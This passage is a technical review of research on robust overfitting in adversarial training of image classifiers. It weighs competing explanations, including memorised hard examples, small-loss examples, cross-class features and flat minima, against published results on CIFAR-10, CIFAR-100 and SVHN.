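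Tian's thesis states that the reason for the rise in dispersion remains unclear. A later chapter partly attributes robust overfitting to the sign function that PGD applies to the gradient. If a pixel's gradient changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, its sign jumps from +1 to −1 and reverses the whole step for that pixel. A tiny change in the network can therefore produce a very different perturbation, which weakens the theoretical guarantee that the network will generalise. However, PGD uses the same sign function before and after the learning-rate cut, so this can't explain when robust overfitting begins. Robust overfitting also occurs under ℓ2 limits, where attacks usually follow the gradient itself, so the sign function isn't essential. Tian extends the argument to a wider family of attacks similar to PGD.

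### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues examine which features the network loses after the learning-rate cut. They distinguish class-specific features, which belong to one class, from cross-class features, which several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

Early in training, when losses are large, features shared between classes and features specific to one class both help to lower them. Wheels, for example, are good evidence that a photograph doesn't show a cat or a frog. Once the network has ruled out the other classes, wheels become a hindrance, because they also raise the score for "truck" on a photograph of a car. A one-hot label gives "truck" a target of zero, so the network can lower the loss further by ignoring wheels and relying on, say, the shape of the roof. It then has less evidence to use when it classifies a new photograph under attack.

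Wei and colleagues measure the use of cross-class features in the last layer of the network, where the score for each class is a weighted sum of feature values. For each class, they average each feature's contribution to that class's score over attacked test images of the class. They then compute the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors for each pair of classes, which is 1 if the same features matter in the same proportions. The sum of the positive similarities is the class attribution similarity (CAS). With ten classes and each pair counted twice, its maximum is 90.

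| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 (%) | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes falls from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. At larger budgets, the network learns fewer cross-class features to begin with and loses fewer later, and its robust accuracy also falls less. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the best and last checkpoints hardly differ. Wei and colleagues found the same loss of similarity on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 limit, and in a vision transformer, a different type of network. In ordinary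 training, the similarity was lower and changed little in the later stages.

In every row of the table, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than epoch 10 but higher robust accuracy. This is a problem for the theory, because if a network can be more robust while using fewer cross-class features, CAS can't be what mainly determines robustness. CAS might also fall simply because a network that fits its training labels more closely separates the classes more sharply. The fall would then accompany robust overfitting without causing it.

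Wei and colleagues illustrate the loss with maps of the image regions that matter most to the network. On an attacked photograph of a car, the best checkpoint uses most of the car, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint uses only the roof and misclassifies the image. The network got all six example images right at the best checkpoint and wrong at the last, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

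### Soft labels and a three-class model

The theory would explain why soft labels reduce robust overfitting. If the target for a car is 85% "car" and 10% "truck", the network is penalised less for using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. When Wei and colleagues trained with distillation, CAS differed little between the best and last checkpoints. They expect temporal ensembling to work the same way.

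On this view, a one-hot label can push the network to discard useful evidence even when the attacked image's label is correct and unambiguous. This is the point on which the theory most directly conflicts with the label-noise account, although both recommend softer targets. The theory is also consistent with the finding in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that a teacher with nearly one-hot predictions doesn't prevent robust overfitting.

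Wei and colleagues support their theory with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. All the features have mean μ and standard deviation σ where they are present and are zero elsewhere. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the class-specific features and w₂ to the shared ones. They prove that training sets w₂ to zero once the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold, while w₁ always stays positive. For their loss, the threshold works out as

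ε₀ = ½ · (μ − σ/√π)

A second theorem states that raising w₂ towards w₁ always makes the true class more likely to beat another class under attack. Its formula compares the true class with one rival at a time, but the true class has to beat both for the answer to be correct. Together, the theorems therefore suggest, but do not prove, that training discards features that would have improved robustness.

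When μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, ε is above the threshold of 0.36. Raising w₂ from zero to w₁ then increases the chance of beating one given rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%. In this example, training therefore improves robust accuracy by dropping the shared features. The model shows that shared features are more fragile than class-specific ones, and a further theorem shows that label smoothing raises the threshold. But the model doesn't establish that losing shared features reduces robust accuracy, and it can't produce a rise and fall because it describes only the end of training.

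The cross-class theory still offers a plausible mechanism for the small-loss account. The pressure to discard shared features begins when the loss is already fairly small, because the remaining loss then comes mostly from similar classes. If training stopped fitting an image at that point, as in the removal experiments, the pressure from that image would stop too. Wei and colleagues present their theory alongside memorisation, saying that the network also memorises its training images and their adversarial versions, and that this lowers the training loss further.

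Researchers have not settled how much of the damage comes from lost features and how much from memorised noise. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung favour noise. They observe that the network still correctly classifies the clean versions of test images on which it has lost robustness, and conclude that it keeps the features it needs but adds memorised noise, which an attacker can exploit. Their observation doesn't rule out a loss of shared features, because the remaining ones, such as a car's roof, may be enough to identify a car in a clean photograph but not in one an attacker has altered.

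## Whether the two sides mean different examples

The memorisation account and the small-loss account appear to place the cause of robust overfitting at opposite ends of the loss scale. Yu and colleagues wrote that the memorisation paper attributes it to large-loss data, whereas their own experiments point to small-loss data. Hameed and Buesser, in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, called the explanations "conflicting", but softened this to "seemingly conflicting" later in the paper. Tian and Mao repeated the point a year later. They also observed that every known remedy lowers robust test error by only a few points, and suggested that robust overfitting may have several causes.

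Later papers mostly don't address the conflict. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites work from both sides together, as evidence that networks memorise "non-robust examples". Lee and colleagues list both papers among earlier remedies without comparing their explanations. Lin and colleagues come closest to connecting the two explanations. They describe images whose loss has recently become small as memorised, but don't ask whether these are the hard images of the earlier account.

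The phrase "large-loss data" comes largely from other researchers' summaries. Dong, Xu and colleagues themselves object to one-hot labels on images near a class boundary, because they make the network over-confident. But a network that is confident in the true class has a small loss by definition. Hameed and Buesser write that temporal ensembling stops the network from "assigning high confidence to samples with large loss". If this refers to confidence in the true class, it makes sense only if the loss was large before the network became confident.

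### One image under five measures

The studies sort their examples in different ways. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared the adversarial losses that trained networks give to each image. Liu and colleagues averaged each image's adversarial loss over all epochs. Lee and colleagues counted how often the network misclassified each image, though in their main removal experiments they counted only up to epoch 90. Yu and colleagues used the adversarial loss at the current training step, and Lin and colleagues used the current loss on the clean image.

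In an invented example, a CIFAR-10 image has an adversarial loss of 2.6 for the 100 epochs before the learning-rate cut and 0.4 for the 100 epochs after it. Its true-class probability under attack rises from 7% to 67%, while its clean loss falls from 1.3 to 0.2.

| Measure | Value for this image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss under the trained network | 0.4 | Hard, if most images end lower |
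| Adversarial loss averaged over all epochs | 1.5 | Hard, if most images average less |
| Share of epochs with a wrong answer under attack, up to epoch 90 | 100% | Hard |
| Current adversarial loss, threshold 1.5 | 2.6, then 0.4 | Large-loss, then small-loss |
| Current clean loss, threshold 1.5 | 1.3, then 0.2 | Small-loss both times |

The memorisation side would call this image a hard example that the network has memorised, while Yu and colleagues would call it a transformed small-loss example. Both descriptions are correct.

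"Hard" describes an image's loss relative to other images, while "small-loss" means that its loss is below a threshold. The hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 images however well the network does. The small-loss group is almost empty at the start of training, when the network's predictions are close to random, and grows as the network fits more images. An image can therefore belong to both groups, and many probably do late in training.

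Lin and colleagues found an overlap of about 90% between the images with the smallest clean losses and those with the smallest adversarial losses, which suggests that it hardly matters which loss is used to sort examples. But Liu and colleagues found that the difficulty rank of an example shifted by an average of 0.17 between clean and adversarial training, about half the shift expected between two unrelated rankings. A difficulty ranking from ordinary training is therefore a poor substitute for one from adversarial training. The two results are compatible because Lin and colleagues compared two losses from one network at the same point in training, while Liu and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways.

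### How small a "small" loss is

The thresholds that Yu and colleagues chose for their remedy also make the two groups overlap. An example counts as small-loss if the network gives its true class a probability above 22% on CIFAR-10 or 1.8% on CIFAR-100, about twice what guessing would give. Many such examples are far from easy. If the network gives a cat image a 60% probability of being a dog and 30% of being a cat, the loss is 1.2 and the image counts as small-loss, even though the network misclassifies it.

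For the same reason, a "large-loss" image at these thresholds is one on which the network has made almost no progress. The images that Dong, Xu and colleagues worry about are large-loss early in training but stop being so once the network begins to fit them.

### A possible reconciliation

Both accounts could be right if the damage comes from images whose loss stays high until about the first learning-rate cut and then falls, though none of these papers proposes this. The memorisation account would then be identifying these images by their earlier high loss, and the small-loss account by their later low loss.

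Several results fit this inference. Yu and colleagues traced robust overfitting mainly to examples whose loss had become small after the learning-rate cut, while Liu and colleagues saw no robust overfitting in a network trained on only the easiest 10,000 images. If small losses were harmful in themselves, that network should have overfitted badly, because its training images were the quickest to reach a small loss.

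The reconciliation also explains why removing small-loss examples prevents robust overfitting under either account. The removal rule stops training on any image whose loss drops below the threshold, whatever its earlier loss. It would remove the invented image above at a loss of 1.5, long before the loss reached 0.4. The rule prevents both the memorisation of hard images and the further fitting of easy ones, so we can't tell from its success which of the two causes the overfitting.

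Hameed and Buesser's experiment with the two sides' remedies gives weaker support. They trained networks with temporal ensembling, with the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT, and with both. These are the final accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Plain training (%) | Temporal ensembling (%) | Weight perturbation (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.64 | 48.95 | 49.96 | 50.46 |
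| CIFAR-100 | 19.97 | 25.10 | 26.48 | 26.58 |
| SVHN | 39.97 | 39.65 | 49.20 | 49.89 |

If the remedies dealt with separate causes, using both should help more than using one. Combining them gained at most 0.7 points over weight perturbation alone, which is close to the variation between runs. This could mean that both remedies restrain the same images, or that weight perturbation removes most of the overfitting by itself and leaves little for a second method to do.

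On SVHN, temporal ensembling had no effect in Hameed and Buesser's experiments, although Dong, Xu and colleagues had reported that it nearly closed the gap on the same dataset. Hameed and Buesser attribute their result to timing, because the network fits SVHN with high confidence very early, before their penalty switches on near the first learning-rate cut. If so, the learning-rate cut is the wrong place to divide early from late fitting on SVHN, and a definition of "transformed" examples that depends on it won't carry over from CIFAR-10.

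### The result that doesn't fit

The reconciliation does not easily explain Yu and colleagues' other removal experiment. From about epoch 100, they excluded examples with a large current loss, but robust overfitting hardly changed. The invented image, with a loss of 2.6, should have been among the excluded examples, so the network should not have been able to memorise it.

Lee and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result in an experiment with similar timing. They trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which half were the hardest and half a random selection, until the learning-rate cut. They then continued in three ways. Robust test accuracy fell when they kept all the images and when they kept only the hard ones, but rose when they kept only the random ones. The last two runs used 10,000 images each, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. (A training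 set made up half of the hardest images is unusual, however, and may exaggerate their effect.)

Timing alone therefore doesn't resolve the contradiction. The choice of attack is unlikely to explain it either. When Lee and colleagues left out the hardest 5,000 images from the start, final accuracy rose under PGD, from 50.25% to 52.36%, and under a stronger adaptive attack, from 46.07% to 48.81%. Three other differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested them.

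The most important difference may be that Lee and colleagues removed a fixed list of images permanently, whereas Yu and colleagues applied a rule at every step that excluded an image only while its loss was above a limit. An excluded image's loss can fall below the limit even while the network isn't training on it. Robust accuracy on test images jumps just after the learning-rate cut, even though the network never trains on them, so the loss on many excluded training images probably drops as well. Random crops and flips also change an image's loss from one epoch to the next. Once an image returns, the network can fit it, which lowers its loss further and keeps it in training. The rule would then delay memorisation without preventing it. Yu and colleagues don't report how many images they excluded or how many returned.

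The rule may also have excluded many more images than the hardest tenth or fifth, because a large share of CIFAR-10 still has a high adversarial loss before the learning-rate cut. Training on much less data could worsen overfitting and cancel out any gain from removing the hard images. Yu and colleagues did not run a comparison that excluded the same number of random images. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a network trained on 10,000 random images still overfitted, so a small training set doesn't by itself prevent the decline.

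The experiments also differ in whether they keep images of middling difficulty. Training on the easiest fifth of CIFAR-10 excludes them along with the hardest images. Excluding large-loss examples at epoch 100 keeps middling ones, such as an image whose loss later falls from 1.2 to 0.1. If fitting these images causes much of the robust overfitting, the overfitting should vanish in the first experiment and persist in the second, as it did.

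Some evidence suggests that images of middling difficulty play a role. When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the loss fell steeply late in training for the fourth-hardest tenth of the images as well as for the hardest tenth. Dong, Liu and Shang had to remove 30% of CIFAR-10 to eliminate robust overfitting with PGD-AT. Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% and recovered 2.7 points under the stronger attack, about half the gap that plain training usually shows under AutoAttack.

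When Liu and colleagues trained on growing subsets, adding harder images improved the best checkpoint but not always the final network. This would happen if each band of harder images helped before the best checkpoint and did some damage after it, with no sharp line between harmless and harmful images.

Images of average difficulty can't fully explain robust overfitting, because removing only the hardest images already reduces it. If they do contribute, one side's "hard" examples would have to include them, and the other side's "small-loss" examples would have to exclude images that were easy from the beginning.

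### Whether any floor on the loss would do

Removing small-loss examples in effect sets a minimum for each image's loss. Perhaps any such minimum would prevent robust overfitting, in which case the success of removing them would be little evidence about the role of particular images.

The simplest floor is flooding, which reverses training whenever the average loss falls below a chosen level. Zhu and Rao used it on language models. Two other papers use or adapt flooding, but neither tests robust overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds it to one-step adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. *AdaFlood* (2023) addresses overfitting in general and sets a separate floor for each example according to its difficulty, because reducing the loss on outliers and mislabelled examples may not help. This reasoning is close to that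 of the memorisation account.

Flooding would also be a poor substitute for Yu and colleagues' rule, because it acts on the average loss of a batch. Suppose a batch contains two images, with losses of 0.1 and 2.5, and the floor is 1.5. The average is 1.3, so flooding pushes up the loss on both images, including the one the network has barely begun to learn. A floor applied to each image separately would exclude the first and keep training on the second.

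Lee and colleagues' remedy gives better evidence on where a floor is needed. They use label smoothing, with a target probability of λ for the true class. Training loss is then lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of λ, and any further confidence raises it. This amounts to a soft floor of −ln λ on the ordinary cross-entropy.

Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, sets λ separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, the easiest image has a target of 1 and the hardest has a target of 0.5, which correspond to floors of 0 and 0.69. For comparison, they gave every image a target of 0.9, which corresponds to a floor of 0.11. The average target was almost the same in both, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of how the smoothing is distributed across images.

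| Training (strong adaptive attack, 8/255) | No smoothing (%) | Equal smoothing (%) | More smoothing on hard images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 51.80 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 27.36 | 27.67 | 29.33 |

Smoothing all labels equally barely changed robust accuracy, while concentrating the smoothing on hard images raised accuracy by one to two points. In a separate test, smoothing only the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy. A floor on the loss therefore helps only the images with a history of errors, which favours the memorisation account.

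These runs lasted 110 epochs and ended only ten epochs after the first learning-rate cut, so they are better evidence about peak accuracy than about a long decline. The equal floor of 0.11 is also far lower than Yu and colleagues' threshold of 1.5, which restrains both hard and easy images. A fairer comparison would apply a floor of 1.5 to every image in one run, only the historically hard images in another, and only the easy ones in a third.

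### An experiment that could decide

Lee and colleagues removed either hard images or an equal number of easy ones at epoch 90, which is already close to a decisive test. But they scored each network at its best checkpoint, which leaves out the later decline in robust accuracy, and they didn't separate hard images that the network later fits from those it never fits.

A better test would fix the groups by their loss history and then remove each group permanently.

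1. Train several networks on all of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD-AT, recording every image's adversarial loss at each epoch and saving each network just before the learning-rate cut.
2. Average the loss histories across networks, leaving out the network under test, so that chance events in its own run don't decide which images belong to which group.
3. Sort the images into those with a small loss both before and after the cut, those that go from large to small, and those that stay large.
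4. Draw the same number of images from each group, with the classes balanced, and draw a random set of the same size as a control.
5. Return to the saved networks, remove one set for good, and train to epoch 200.
6. Compare the best–last gaps under AutoAttack.

Averaging in step 2 matters because it is unclear how stable the rankings are. Liu and colleagues report that ranks shifted by an average of about 0.02 between repeated runs in one comparison and 0.09 in another.

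The accounts make different predictions about the gap, relative to removing random images:

| Images removed | If late fitting of hard images does the damage | If fitting any small-loss image does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss throughout | No improvement | Smaller gap |
| Large loss, then small | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| Large loss throughout | Little change | Little change |

The first row can separate the two accounts because they lead to different expected results. Yu and colleagues' finding about transformed examples suggests that removing the always-easy images would not help, but the groups they used changed membership and were of unknown size. The second row can't separate the accounts because both sides expect the same result.

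Splitting that second group further, by loss before the cut, would show whether difficulty matters beyond the late fall in loss. Two images might both end at a loss of 0.3, for example, but start at 1.6 and 3.0. Removing either kind should help equally if the network's present confidence matters, whereas removing the kind that started higher should help more if memorisation of hard images is the cause. The same comparison would test whether middling images explain why robust overfitting survived the removal of large-loss examples. Repeating that removal with a fixed list of images would test the other explanation, that excluded images had returned to training.

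These experiments don't require unusual resources. Liu and colleagues report that 200 epochs of adversarial training with a ResNet-18 took about six hours on a machine with four graphics cards from 2017. Training five reference networks and continuing each in six ways from epoch 100 would take about five days on that machine, plus the time to run AutoAttack.

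## What successful remedies can and cannot show

Dong, Xu and colleagues use temporal ensembling to support the memorisation account, and Yu and colleagues use the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT to support the small-loss account. Both remedies keep robust accuracy from falling late in training, which each group counts as evidence for its own explanation. That inference is valid only if the remedy changes the supposed cause and nothing else.

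### The two remedies side by side

In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser trained ResNet-18 networks with each remedy, with both and with neither, and averaged five runs. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | AutoAttack, best → last (%) | Gap (points) | Clean accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 48.04 → 42.64 | 5.40 | 84.37 |
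| Temporal ensembling | 49.99 → 48.95 | 1.04 | 82.73 |
| Weight perturbation | 50.43 → 49.96 | 0.47 | 81.78 |
| Both | 50.67 → 50.46 | 0.21 | 80.74 |

Temporal ensembling removes 81% of the gap and weight perturbation removes 91%. These shares sum to 172%, so the two remedies can't be correcting separate causes whose effects add. Either the remedies overlap in what they change, or the decline occurs only when both causes are present, so that removing either one prevents most of it.

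The lack of an added gain from combining weight perturbation with the temporal-ensembling penalty is weaker evidence, partly because weight perturbation alone leaves so little of a gap to close. Hameed and Buesser also gave the penalty a weight of 300 when they used it alone but 30 in the combined run, which therefore tested a much milder version of it.

In their measurements, more than 40% of the training examples had an adversarial loss below 0.5 by the end of plain training. The share was about 20% with weight perturbation and in between with temporal ensembling. The two remedies therefore seem to overlap, since temporal ensembling, the memorisation side's remedy, also limits the number of small-loss examples, and weight perturbation, the small-loss side's remedy, also curbs confidence.

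Conversely, Hameed and Buesser increased the share of small-loss examples by adding a loss on clean images to each remedy. In the combined method, a similar change widened the AutoAttack gap from 0.21 points to 1.29. To regain clean accuracy with less harm to robustness, they trained on "helper" examples, which are images taken from the first step of the attack at which the network misclassifies them. With these, the combined method's final clean accuracy rose to 83.75% and its AutoAttack accuracy hardly changed.

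Temporal ensembling failed on SVHN, leaving a gap of 6.16 points, compared with 5.62 for plain training. Hameed and Buesser attribute this to its late start, at epoch 90. If the network already gives the true class a probability of 95% by then, the running average is also near 95%, and the penalty for staying there is close to zero. A failure like this doesn't show whether memorised hard images cause the decline on SVHN, so failed remedies are no more reliable as evidence of the cause than successful ones.

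### Flat minima

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which predates the dispute, Wu, Xia and Wang propose a remedy unrelated to whether images are hard or easy. They start from the idea that a network generalises better when it settles in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights leave the training loss low, than in a sharp one, where the same changes raise it steeply.

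To measure flatness, they move the weights w by a distance α in a random direction d and compute

g(α) = ρ(w + αd)

where ρ is the average adversarial loss on the training set. They attack the images afresh at every point, because adversarial examples made for the original weights are too weak against the shifted ones. Earlier studies had reused old adversarial examples and had failed to find a clear link between flatness and robustness.

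In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the curve of g stayed flat up to the best checkpoint at epoch 103 and then grew steeper. Over the same period, the gap between training and test robust accuracy widened to 84% versus 43%. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under an ℓ2 limit, and with gentler learning-rate schedules.

Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), treats the weights much as PGD treats the image:

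1. Attack every image in the batch.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that raises the batch's total loss fastest. The shift in each layer may be at most a small fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights, usually 0.5% or 1%.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply the gradient to the original weights.

Training takes about 8% longer. The network can only lower its loss by finding weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

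Wu and colleagues justify this with a bound from earlier theoretical work. Leaving aside a complexity term that shrinks with more data, it has the form

robust test error ≤ robust training error + average rise in training error when the weights change at random

The last term is the sharpness of the minimum. AWP controls it by limiting the worst possible rise in loss, which is always at least as large as the average rise. The bound limits the difference between training and test error, but it can't be used to predict when test error should start to rise.

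One of Wu and colleagues' own controls fits poorly with the flat-minimum account. When they trained networks with random weight shifts as long as the weights themselves (γ = 1), the minimum became about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005, but test robustness got worse. They argue that such large shifts stop the network from fitting its training data, and that flatness helps only if training accuracy is also high. They make the same point about early stopping, which gave the flattest minimum of the standard methods they compared but not the highest robust test accuracy.

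That reply is reasonable, but it makes flatness only part of an explanation. Sharpness could also be a by-product of memorisation. If a network fits individual images through finely tuned weights, changing those weights will undo the fit and raise the loss steeply. The sharpening after epoch 103 would then be a sign of late fitting rather than a rival cause of robust overfitting.

### Whether the choice of examples matters

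AWP shifts the weights to raise the loss of the whole batch, while MLCAT's weight perturbation counts only examples whose loss is below a threshold. Comparing the two shows whether selecting small-loss examples makes a difference. The papers used the same type of network, learning-rate schedule and attacks, and their results for plain training agree to within a point.

| Dataset (PGD-20, 8/255) | AWP, best → last (%) | Gap (points) | MLCAT weight perturbation, best → last (%) | Gap (points) |
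|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.39 → 54.73 | 0.66 | 58.48 → 57.65 | 0.83 |
| SVHN | 59.12 → 55.87 | 3.25 | 60.34 → 57.79 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.71 → 30.28 | 0.43 | 31.27 → 30.57 | 0.70 |

Selecting small-loss examples makes no consistent difference to the gap, which is smaller with AWP on two of the three datasets. It raises robust accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10, but most of that advantage may be an artefact of evaluating with PGD. On a wide residual network, MLCAT's best checkpoint beats AWP's by 4.4 points under PGD-20 (62.50% against 58.14%) and by 0.6 points under AutoAttack (54.65% against 54.04%).

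AWP stops the decline equally well without distinguishing between small and large losses, which weakens MLCAT as evidence for the small-loss account but doesn't refute the account. AWP also raises the loss of small-loss examples, since they are part of the batch, and Yu and colleagues found in the companion paper that perturbing the weights for large-loss examples alone did not stop the decline. The small-loss examples may well have to be included, but the comparison shows that leaving the others out does no more to stop the decline.

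### Averaging weights and softening labels

Other remedies smooth the network or its targets. In 2021, Chen and colleagues averaged the network's weights over training and added distillation from two networks they had trained earlier, one robustly and one in the ordinary way. This combination closed most of the gap in the comparison by Dong, Xu and colleagues. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attributed the benefit of averaging to flatter minima.

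Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it at every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999, so half of the weight average came from about the last 700 steps, or about seven epochs at their batch size. Their training continued for more than 130 epochs after the learning-rate cut, so by the end the average contained almost nothing from before the decline. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged network overfit, though more slowly than the network it was averaging.

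Dong and colleagues found that the combined method did not consistently prevent robust overfitting when they changed the epoch at which averaging starts or the value of τ. Chen and colleagues had considered averaging and the ordinary teacher essential, but Dong and colleagues eliminated the decline with the robust teacher alone after tuning its temperature and weight. This is evidence that softer labels, rather than flat minima, prevent the decline, although they need not do so by correcting wrong labels.

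Averaging weights also raises robustness for a reason unrelated to overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues saved three copies of one network at different points in a training run where robust accuracy did not decline. The copies had nearly the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights acts roughly like letting such copies vote, so it still improved robust accuracy after extra data had removed robust overfitting. A rise in robust accuracy can't show that a method has fixed the cause of a decline if the method also helps where there is no decline.

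### More varied images

Rebuffi and colleagues tested three ways of altering the training images while training without weight averaging. MixUp and CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another, stopped the decline, but Cutout did not. The result with MixUp depended on how strongly they blended the images, since weak blending left the overfitting in place and strong blending prevented the network from learning enough.

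MixUp and CutMix may have worked because more varied images are harder to memorise. But in their standard forms, both also mix the labels of the two images, while Cutout keeps the one-hot label. The methods that worked are therefore the ones that normally soften the labels, which should also help if label noise causes robust overfitting. Testing a version of CutMix that keeps a single one-hot label would help to separate the two explanations.

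Even ordinary random crops have a large effect. Without weight averaging, a wide residual network reached 53.66% robust accuracy with random crops and 42.27% with no augmentation. Researchers usually call training with random crops "plain", so most studies of robust overfitting already include a fairly strong remedy from the start.

### Training on generated images

Extra data removes the decline more completely than any of these methods. Rebuffi and colleagues saw robust overfitting disappear when they added 500,000 outside images labelled by a classifier. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) got the same result without outside data in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. (This is a different Wang from the one who proposed the game account.) They added training images from a published diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step and was itself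 trained only on CIFAR-10.

Each epoch contained 50,000 images in total however many they had generated, with 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, the network therefore saw each original photograph about 120 times. The number of times it saw each generated image depended on the size of the generated set, and the table adds this figure to their results for a wide residual network:

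| Generated images | Average uses of each | AutoAttack, best → last (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 → 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 → 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 → 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 → 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 → 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 → 63.50 | +0.15 |
| 50 million | less than 1 | 64.53 → 64.51 | −0.02 |

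Robust overfitting practically disappears with 500,000 or more generated images, and it doesn't return with longer training. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, robust accuracy was 67.31% at the best checkpoint and 67.30% at the last. The standard setup in these experiments includes weight averaging, TRADES and mild label smoothing, so the nine-point drop in the first row presumably occurred despite all three.

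Generated data also makes some other remedies redundant. In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a wide residual network from 54.44% to 57.50%, but with a million generated images it lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 63.35% to 62.81%. CutMix and generated data seem to be substitutes, as with temporal ensembling and weight perturbation.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained at a larger scale to derive scaling laws, which predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. In those runs, the network saw each generated image only once. They report that "overfitting" sets in sooner on lower-quality generated images, meaning that the test loss stops improving as they add more images of that kind. The network is probably learning how poor generated images differ from real ones, since it can't memorise repeated images if it sees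 each one only once. Their most robust network trained on one original image for every seven generated images, and another that never trained on an original photograph still reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) lists extra and generated images as a way to eliminate robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model improves robustness beyond what generated images achieve.

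### Which account expects this

The memorisation account predicts the disappearance of robust overfitting most directly, because a network can't memorise an image it sees once or not at all. Wang and colleagues found that as the generated set grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. Without generated images, the training loss came close to zero.

The result also fits the small-loss account. If the network fits its training data less closely, fewer examples reach a very small loss, so fewer can do harm. But this account doesn't explain why dataset size should matter, and that explanation would have to come from the memorisation account.

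The absence of a decline in robust accuracy with much larger training sets is harder to reconcile with the label-noise account in its simplest form. Attacks at a budget of 8/255 should make the same proportion of labels wrong in a set of 50 million images as in a set of 50,000. The lower bound on label noise that Dong and colleagues derived even rises slightly with more data, because its allowance for sampling error shrinks. Wrong labels may still contribute to the decline, but only where the network can fit them. Better labels could explain the result for the set of one million images, since Wang and colleagues kept only the fifth of their images that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but they kept every image for the larger sets, where the decline was also absent.

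Adding images cures robust overfitting, and so does removing low-quality ones. Both results make sense if the damage comes from hard images that have few others like them in the training set. Xu, Liu and colleagues had explained the poor robustness of atypical images in the same way. Millions of generated images may supply the similar ones that were missing.

The 2,400-epoch run complicates this story. A fifth of each epoch consisted of originals, so the network saw every CIFAR-10 photograph about 480 times, including the hard ones, with the usual labels and perturbation budget. Repeated training on hard images is therefore not enough on its own to cause a decline. Wang and colleagues don't report robust accuracy separately for the hard originals. If the network still fitted nearly all of them, then memorising hard images would be harmless alongside suitable other images, and the memorisation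 account would need revision. If it no longer did, the account would gain support. Anyone with the trained network and a difficulty ranking could check this in an afternoon.

### Changing the attacker's objective

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss that the attacker maximises, rather than the images or labels. Ideally the attacker would maximise the number of errors, but this number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so PGD maximises the cross-entropy instead. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound is a sound strategy for the trainer because the error cannot exceed it, but raising it is a poor strategy for the attacker because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

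Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a cat in either of two ways. After the first alteration, the network gives "cat" a probability of 11%, "dog" 9% and each of the eight other classes 10%. After the second, it gives "cat" 49% and "dog" 51%. Only the second alteration makes the network misclassify the photograph, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 after the first and 0.71 after the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first. The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT exploits a similar weakness.

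Robey and colleagues let the two players pursue different goals. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class j beats the true class y:

max over j ≠ y and |δ| ≤ ε of [ f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ]

where f gives the network's output scores. If this margin is positive, the attack has succeeded, and if the largest possible margin is zero or less, no successful attack exists. The algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 that means nine attacks per image instead of one.

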